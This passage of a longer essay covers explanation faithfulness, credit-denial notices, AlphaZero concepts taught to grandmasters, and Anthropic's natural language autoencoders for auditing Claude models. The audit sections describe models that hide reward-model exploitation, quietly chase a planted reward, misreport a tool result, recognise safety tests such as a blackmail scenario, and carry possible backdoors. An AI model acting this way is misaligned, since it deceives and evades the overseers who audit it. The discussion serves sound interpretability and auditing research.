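Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that they differ in three choices:

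- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one score

They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices. A list of two features could mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and someone has to decide which claim to test. They think one can justify the choice by appealing to the question that the explanation answers, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves.

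American lenders who refuse someone credit must state their "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this requirement, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history and late payments. To find each factor's share, it switches the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of switching that factor. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

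One choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. In illustrating their method, the Wells Fargo researchers used a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone who only just qualifies, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and help her see where she fell short. The official interpretation partly supports this, since one of its examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But another example uses the average of all applicants, so the rules alone don't settle which profile to use.

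It is harder to decide what to do about factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently:

| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo method | Drop in risk if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
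| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help her more. If the lender had the wrong figure for her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If the penalty of 4 applied whenever *either* factor was bad, correcting one would leave the penalty in place, so this ranking would treat both factors as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A printed rule would have avoided part of the problem, because its IF part would show the short history and the heavy use of credit together.

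Their argument that the choice of test depends on the explanation's purpose is convincing, but it doesn't make every choice acceptable. One purpose of the American notices is to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to give their real reasons. If a test compared only real applicants, the income explanation would pass even when the system was deciding by postcode, which may stand in for race. Their framework also covers only tests that alter a model's inputs. Two systems that give the same output for every input could reach it by different steps, and telling them apart would require intervening inside them.

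### Conditions for a faithful translation

The tests, together with the record of the rule-based systems, suggest five conditions for reading a faithful explanation off an internal representation.

1. **The system executes the same thing that the translator translates.** MYCIN met this condition because it printed the LISP expressions that it ran. Intervention can check it: edit the representation and see whether the system's behaviour changes to match. If somebody changed the £30,000 in the lender's surrogate to £40,000, no applicant would get a different decision.

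2. **The translation preserves what the primitives do.** MYCIN's English text met this condition only partly, because it left out the 0.2 threshold in `SAME`. Counterfactual simulation can expose such a gap, since readers of Rule 009 would probably mispredict what it does with a doubtful coccus. An auditor could then find the threshold by intervention, lowering the certainty until the rule failed.

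3. **The explanation includes control.** Control covers which rule the interpreter tries next, when it stops, and how it combines evidence. A gap here is a failure of coverage, and intervention can help to find it. If someone renumbered MYCIN's rules, it would ask its questions in a different order, while the English text of each rule stayed the same. Anyone relying on that text would have no explanation for the change.

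4. **The system makes the record during the decision.** None of the three tests can establish when somebody produced an explanation. Intervention can only show that it is wrong, as when an auditor enters a healthy fern from the shop that once sold rotten ones and the program still diagnoses root rot. A reconstructed explanation that happened to be right would pass, so designers also have to inspect the code that writes the record. This condition is more of a safeguard than a strict requirement, since a program that always behaves the same way can produce an accurate record later by running the case again.

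5. **The reader's words mean what the system's terms do.** "Stable" kidney function in the Digitalis Advisor and "significant" in MYCIN both failed this condition. Deletion can't detect such a mismatch. If removing the concept that FACE's users call "fur" ruins the network's accuracy, the concept matters, but it might respond to a texture that carpets share. Counterfactual simulation can detect it if the observers are the intended readers and some of the altered inputs are borderline, such as a rabbit with its fur shaved off or a kidney that works badly but steadily.

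## Can people learn from the representations of a system that outplays them?

A translated explanation helps only readers who already have words for what the system computes. Doctors knew most of MYCIN's terms because doctors had supplied them. Experts supplied no terms or strategic rules for AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. Chess players may therefore have no name for some of what it computes.

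People have names for much of what AlphaZero represents. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for ideas that appear in AlphaZero's play but not in human play, and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

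### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. The list at layer 19 has 16,384 numbers.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Here is an invented example with three activations:

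| Position | Activations | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the line of play that AlphaZero prefers | 5, 3, 1 | 0, 2, −1 | 0 + 6 − 1 = 5 |
| In a line that it rates lower | 9, 1, 2 | 0, 2, −1 | 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 |

Nobody has to tell the method which concept to look for. It compares the line that AlphaZero prefers with an inferior line from the same search, on the assumption that some concept makes the difference. It then looks for weights *v* that satisfy

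v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations t moves into the preferred line and the inferior one. Among the weights that satisfy this, the method picks the set with the smallest total size, which pushes most of them to zero and keeps the concept concise. (Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition, so the search has to rule that out.) Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. If AlphaZero rated the two lines about equally, the researchers ignored the pair, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

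A small number of positions is easy to separate when there are thousands of weights to adjust. Schut and colleagues therefore also compare the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off a move or two later. This makes accidental solutions less likely, but many of the resulting vectors still represent a familiar idea or apply to only one position.

### Filtering the candidates

The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so AlphaZero had learned whatever separated them late in training.

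They then checked whether each candidate concept was teachable. For each concept, they collected prototypes, positions where the preferred line scores higher on the concept than an inferior line at every step. They needed a student that could play chess but didn't know the concept, so they used an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, the latest one that agreed with the finished network's move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

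The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training. Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so they may be learning general chess skills from the prototypes as well as the concept.

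The filter for novelty compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. Schut and colleagues ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. The board positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so that can't explain the difference. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in each set of games:

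novelty = error using the human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

Novelty is the error left by the human directions minus the error left by AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.30 and 0.22 would give a novelty of 0.08. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions left a lower error no matter how many directions the researchers used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

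The novelty score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't show that no human knows the concept. A grandmaster might understand an idea and still avoid it in tournaments because working it out under time pressure is too risky.

### The test with four grandmasters

The four players were among the top 0.004% of ranked players in the world, and all were current or former holders of a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, which made 13 concepts in all. The test had three phases:

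1. The player tried to find AlphaZero's move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, together with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player tried a fresh set of puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

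| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The journal article gives player 4's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, some concepts were harder to teach, and players may sometimes have overthought a position.

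Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Their counts imply a value of at least about 0.32, which would put the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. That is still unlikely to be chance, but the calculation treats three or four concepts tested on the same person as independent, and player 1 alone accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved. They describe the study as only a proof of concept.

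### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on the square e3, which follows the usual advice to bring out the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first, although it ends up on e3 anyway:

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 | White's bishop goes to g5, a Black pawn moves to h6 and attacks it, and the bishop retreats to e3 |
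| 10...O-O | Black castles, which puts the king behind that pawn's side of the board |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 | After exchanges in the centre, White's queen stands on d4 |
| 12...Ng4 | Black moves a knight, which exposes the queen to a Black bishop |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4 | White takes the knight, loses the queen and takes the bishop |

After White's tenth move, the position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, except that the Black pawn is on h6 instead of h7. In the queen sacrifice, White gives up nine points for six by the standard piece values, but stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn on h7, White would be lost.

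In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, a quiet move that prepares several others. In one continuation, it later sacrifices a pawn near its own king with an advance that the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before seeing AlphaZero's continuations, and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive goals, often by placing one's own pieces better. They doubt that this description captures the concept, and concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Much strong chess would fit the description, so nobody could use it as the IF part of a rule. They also found links between the concept and ones that people have already labelled, namely gaining space and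 recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of the concept but don't define it.

The grandmasters therefore learned from example positions and continuations, with no rule stated in words. They could work through AlphaZero's moves and see why each was strong, but had to discover for themselves what the moves had in common. GUIDON's students, by contrast, could read MYCIN's rules but often couldn't see why those rules made sense.

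### What the players may have learned

Schut and colleagues compared their student network with the same network trained on random positions, but their test with people had no such control. Grandmasters who spent an hour on any set of surprising AlphaZero moves might have improved just as much, by learning that the natural move in these puzzles is often wrong. They acknowledge that the players may have been primed in this way, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they already look for unusual ideas routinely. That is reasonable, but a player who gets twelve puzzles wrong and then sees the solutions still learns something about the puzzles as well as about chess.

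Each player had different concepts, so the researchers could have helped to settle this by adding some puzzles from another player's concepts to the third phase. If scores had risen as much on those puzzles as on the player's own, the players would have learned something general, and the specific concepts would explain little of the improvement.

Even if the gain came from the puzzles' shared content, a player could have learned a different idea that also works. For example, they might decide to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king before putting a bishop on its best square. That would lead to 9.Bg5 without considering a queen sacrifice. Grading the reasoning as well as the move makes this less likely, but two ideas can agree on every puzzle in a small test and still differ elsewhere, just as two surrogates can have the same fidelity but provide different explanations. Telling the ideas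 apart would require positions where they lead to different moves. If Black's king had gone to the other side of the board, a pawn on h6 would do it little harm, and a player who still provoked the pawn move would have learned to do so without learning AlphaZero's reason for it.

It is similarly unclear whether AlphaZero itself uses these concepts. The method finds a vector that scores higher in the lines AlphaZero prefers, which doesn't prove that AlphaZero prefers them because of it. One could test this by strengthening the vector's direction in the activations and checking whether AlphaZero's choice of move changes. Schut and colleagues describe such a test in their preprint, but on concepts that people had already labelled. For the new concepts, the main evidence is that they can be taught. But a student can learn from well-chosen examples even if the vector used to choose them plays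 no part in AlphaZero's decisions.

A chess player can benefit from an idea that leads to stronger moves even if AlphaZero doesn't use it, but anyone who wants to explain why AlphaZero made a particular move needs to know whether AlphaZero used that idea.

### Learning without looking inside

People can also learn from a stronger system without anyone examining its activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs. A useful trial of the chess method would therefore compare studying puzzles chosen by concept with simply studying AlphaZero's games.

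*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on learning by watching, this one with a control group. Its 1,155 participants chose paths through networks of nodes, gaining or losing points at each step. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely find this strategy, but a learning program did after training on 1,000 networks.

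The researchers set up 30 populations of five generations each, in which later players could watch someone from the previous generation. Half the populations had three machine players in the first generation, and the rest had only people. In the populations without machines, one of 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, people kept using it in every later generation. Across all 15, including the six that later lost the strategy, roughly 30% to 50% of the players in each generation mentioned it when asked to write down how they had played.

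This is better evidence of what people learned than the chess scores are, because no other strategy could earn more than 2,000 points. It also shows that people can learn from examples alone a strategy they almost never find for themselves. But this strategy can be stated in one sentence and was visible in the machines' moves. AlphaZero's concepts may be much harder to learn.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give some reason to expect this. In a different chess network, they detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form the test missed, so the drop doesn't prove that something foreign to people has replaced them.

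No one seems to have published a repeat of the grandmaster test with more players or a control group, though later papers cite it with few reservations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for instance, credits it with identifying "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans".

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, has since proposed teaching through conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that names new concepts (for example, "super_chess_37") and designs puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability. They have not built this tutor, and they expect it to be hard to evaluate because each learner's replies would change the lesson.

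Schut and colleagues suggest the simpler improvement of letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. The grandmaster who chose 9.Be3 could then have tried the queen sacrifice with the pawn still on h7 and found out why it loses.

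## Can designers audit a language model by translating its internal states into text?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only example positions to learn from, because nobody could put the concepts into words. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method for describing a language model's activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present the tool, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's researchers use it to audit new models before release, looking for reasons that a model doesn't give in its answers.

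An expert who audited MYCIN could trace a wrong diagnosis to a rule that the program had run. An NLA gives the auditor a paragraph describing the model's internal states, and she also has to check whether that paragraph is true, because it isn't something the model ran.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

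```
activation -> verbalizer -> description -> reconstructor -> rebuilt activation
```

Training aims to make the rebuilt activation match the original. If h is the original and ĥ the rebuilt version, the error is the squared distance between them:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to reduce this error. The verbalizer learns by trying descriptions, and training makes those that led to a small error more likely. This process doesn't require correct descriptions, which nobody could supply for most activations because their meanings are unknown.

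Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

Plain copies of the model made a poor starting point, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During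 the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

The independent commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* objects that the descriptions therefore sound like Opus 4.5's idea of a model thinking out loud. That seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the summaries introduce unknown biases, so the inner-monologue tone of a description is hardly evidence of anything.

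The tool also takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which positions to read. Each NLA also reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. However, designers may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA works on lightly retrained versions of its original model with little loss of FVE.

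### What a good reconstruction proves

The reconstructor is not given the activation or the text that the model was processing. If it rebuilds the activation much better than guessing the mean would, the description must have carried information about that particular activation. Better reconstruction should therefore go with more informative descriptions, and up to a point it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew roughly what the activations ought to contain, and scores on all five rose as the FVE rose, though some gains were small, such as one from 83% to 86%.

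But information can reach the reconstructor in a form that misleads or doesn't help a human reader. The two models might develop a private code in which, say, sentence order carries meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In some early runs without the warm start, however, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

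The verbalizer can also score well by quoting text the model has just read, which the auditor already has. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One version, which received activations from 12 neighbouring positions, quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They then trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA, so a short quotation can be enough to achieve most of the full NLA's score.

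Their longer training runs are more direct evidence that reconstruction can improve while the descriptions become less useful. Scores on all their tests of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions got worse at indicating how Qwen had solved a maths problem and when a text's author had lived. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer dropped this information in favour of details that helped the reconstructor more.

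A description can also contain false statements that cost little in reconstruction. Suppose a language model is advising the owner of a sick fern and is about to recommend a new pot. With invented numbers, and a mean-guessing error of 0.5 as before, three descriptions might score like this:

| Description | Error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a fern with yellow leaves wants advice | 0.160 | 0.68 |
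| The same, plus "the model will recommend a new pot" (true) | 0.150 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus "the model will recommend less water" (false) | 0.155 | 0.69 |

The false description scores higher than the one that leaves the plan out, because mentioning watering brings the rebuilt activation closer to the region for plant care. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify an activation in order to rebuild it. A statement about what the activation does in the model raises the score if it brings the reconstruction closer, even if the statement is false.

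### True themes and false details

False statements are common. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the text announces an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA's description correctly refers to a university event that promotes Korean, but places the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They had a smaller Claude model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. The verbalizers made false claims "at a substantial rate" that stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The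 researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and give a specific claim more weight if it recurs.

They also deleted claims one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that a reconstructor that rewarded closeness to the subject would be expected to produce the same results, since true claims are on average the closest.

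An independent test supports the descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders (NLAs), though not decisively. In the draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a published NLA to describe activations from 40 conversations. He compared each description with eight from other conversations, using the NLA's reconstructor to turn the descriptions back into activations and see which came closest to the real one. The right description won all 320 comparisons. He then changed a single claim in each description so that it contradicted the conversation. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points, so this second result may be due to chance.

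Denamganaï counted the verbalizer's own description as the true one. If the claim he altered was already false, the reconstructor was comparing two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. He also tested only claims about the conversation, which an auditor can check by reading it. Neither his test nor the deletions covered claims about what the model suspects or intends, which she can't check that way.

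### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Since the descriptions are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by other methods. They did this with several puzzles from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | What the researchers found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an English message in Russian | It represented the user as a native speaker of Russian | Faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English and answers left in another language |
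| Reported a sum as 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 | It had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that | Features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92" |
| Went through safety tests without mentioning that they were tests | It represented the situation as a test | The descriptions shifted as expected when the researchers changed the prompts or the activations |

The tool was most useful in the Russian case. The word "vodka" in the user's message could have explained why the model answered in Russian, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In four similar cases, in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions referred to the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever to another foreign one. This led the researchers to suspect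 faulty training data, which they then found. This doesn't strictly prove that the data caused the behaviour, but without the descriptions they might not have known what to search for.

The evidence on the rigged tool supports only part of the explanation. The researchers traced which internal features had influenced the answer and confirmed that the model relied on a sum it had already done. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, because the references did not appear earlier. That interpretation is reasonable, but the feature tracing provides no evidence for or against it, and it is the part an auditor would most want to confirm.

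The third puzzle matters because safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. In one such test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and researchers check whether it blackmails him. Opus 4.6 did not. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its internal states included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

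To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these results:

| Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model does damage while coding, such as deleting files | 16% |
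| Ordinary conversations with users | under 1% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one false mention in a sample of 50 tokens. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader who read what the model had written. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

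Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether the model believed it was in a test, so they changed conditions that should affect that belief. More realistic prompts produced the same number of flags or fewer in all eleven tests they rewrote, although some differences were small enough to be noise. Shifting the activations towards a pattern associated with being in a test produced more flags, and shifting them away produced fewer.

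Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but doubt that this shows a belief about being in a test. A state that responded to artificial prompts or the format of exam questions would change in the same way after the rewriting. The shifted activations help a little to rule out these alternatives, because the researchers derived the pattern from prompts that stated outright that the model was being tested. The verbalizer can therefore detect the idea of a test when it is present, but in an ordinary transcript the verbalizer could still be reacting to the format.

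They also say that the advice to confirm each description by another method is "sound exactly where it is least needed". An auditor can find faulty training data, but she has no independent record of a hidden intention to check a description against. This is a serious problem for any method that looks for intentions, though the Russian case shows that some hypotheses nobody would have thought of are fairly easy to confirm.

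### Changing the description to change the answer

Editing a rule in MYCIN changed what the program did. Designers can test an NLA's descriptions in a similar but looser way, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended "had to grab it". The description at the end of the line referred to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version, and took the difference, Δ. They then pushed the model's real activation in that direction:

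new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line ended in "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time. Some lines came out garbled, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme, perhaps because the plan was also stored at other tokens or layers.

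The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the push might have just made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. A push in a random direction had less effect. The result is fragile, since the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

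Šekrst and Geld suggest that the push may have worked like an extra instruction that even numbers incur a penalty. If so, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can produce a message the model responds to, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly. One could test this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If the resulting push worked equally well, the original description would explain little of the effect.

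### Finding a planted motive

For a test with a known answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which are programs whose scores are often used to train language models. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

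An auditing agent, itself a language model, investigated Haiku by questioning it and using tools. The agent succeeded only if it discovered that Haiku knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon; noticing the chocolate was not enough. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that referred to "known reward model biases".

| Training data the agent could search | Result |
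|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success with the NLA, under 3% without it |
| Only the early data, which included the Oxford documents | Searching worked well by itself, and the NLA added nothing |
| All of it | The NLA raised the success rate |

The gain in the first row is large, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that the headline figure comes from the comparison most favorable to the NLA, since a keyword search for the Oxford documents does better. But its claim that the NLA helps only when the agent can't search the data is too strong. Agents with all the data did worse than those with only the early part because they tended to look in the wrong place, and the NLA helped them.

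The researchers also knew which layer to examine. An NLA for the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers used an earlier layer because previous work on the same model had located the idea there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have such work as a guide.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, so its own weights contained what Haiku had learned about the Oxford study. It might have decoded only chocolate from the activation and supplied the rest from those weights. That could mislead an auditor who wants to know whether Haiku was using the study when it added the chocolate, but it isn't a problem if she only wants to know what Haiku has learned, since the verbalizer got that information from Haiku.

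### What a model can and can't put into words

An NLA describes any activation it receives, even one whose contents are hard to put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for the parts of an activation that a model is ready to express.

The lens measures how a tiny change to an activation would alter the words that the model produces at that point or later. A single prompt would show only how the model uses the activation in one context, so the researchers average the effect over 1,000 prompts:

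J = average of (change in a final-layer activation ÷ change in the activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the step that normally turns the final layer into words gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the highest-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

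Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such word directions the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the features they found in the model lay outside the J-space. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate thought. Two of the theory's developers questioned the researchers about early drafts, and the researchers revised their paper partly in response (Dehaene and Naccache 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*).

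This helps auditors in one respect, because the reasoning they most want to follow seems to pass through the part of the model's internal states that it can put into words. The lens also supports some of the NLA findings without relying on a verbalizer that might invent things. In safety tests, the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to exploit reward models, it picked up "reward" and "bias".

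But much of what a model computes can't readily be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that the model responds to but can't describe. An NLA might miss it, so an auditor shouldn't take a lack of suspicious descriptions as a sign of safety. Nobody knows how large this blind spot is. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so some of what lies outside the J-space may only need a longer phrase. An NLA receives the whole activation and may be able to describe parts that the lens misses.

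In its summary of the paper, Anthropic adds that the J-space patterns behind the model's reasoning are smaller in magnitude than its other representations. This points to another weakness in reconstruction as a test. Squared error depends on magnitude, so leaving out a small pattern adds little to an NLA's error, even if the model's answer depends on that pattern.

### Rewarding true claims

Soon after the NLA's release, Lin and Chanin made versions for two open models available on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they called the NLA's false claims a significant shortcoming and asked other researchers for tests that would be hard to game. Bazzani and Mossing have since partly answered such criticism. Mossing also worked on the original NLA.

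One of their tests covers facts that a model picks up but can't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so for these facts an auditor with access to a stronger model would not need the NLA.

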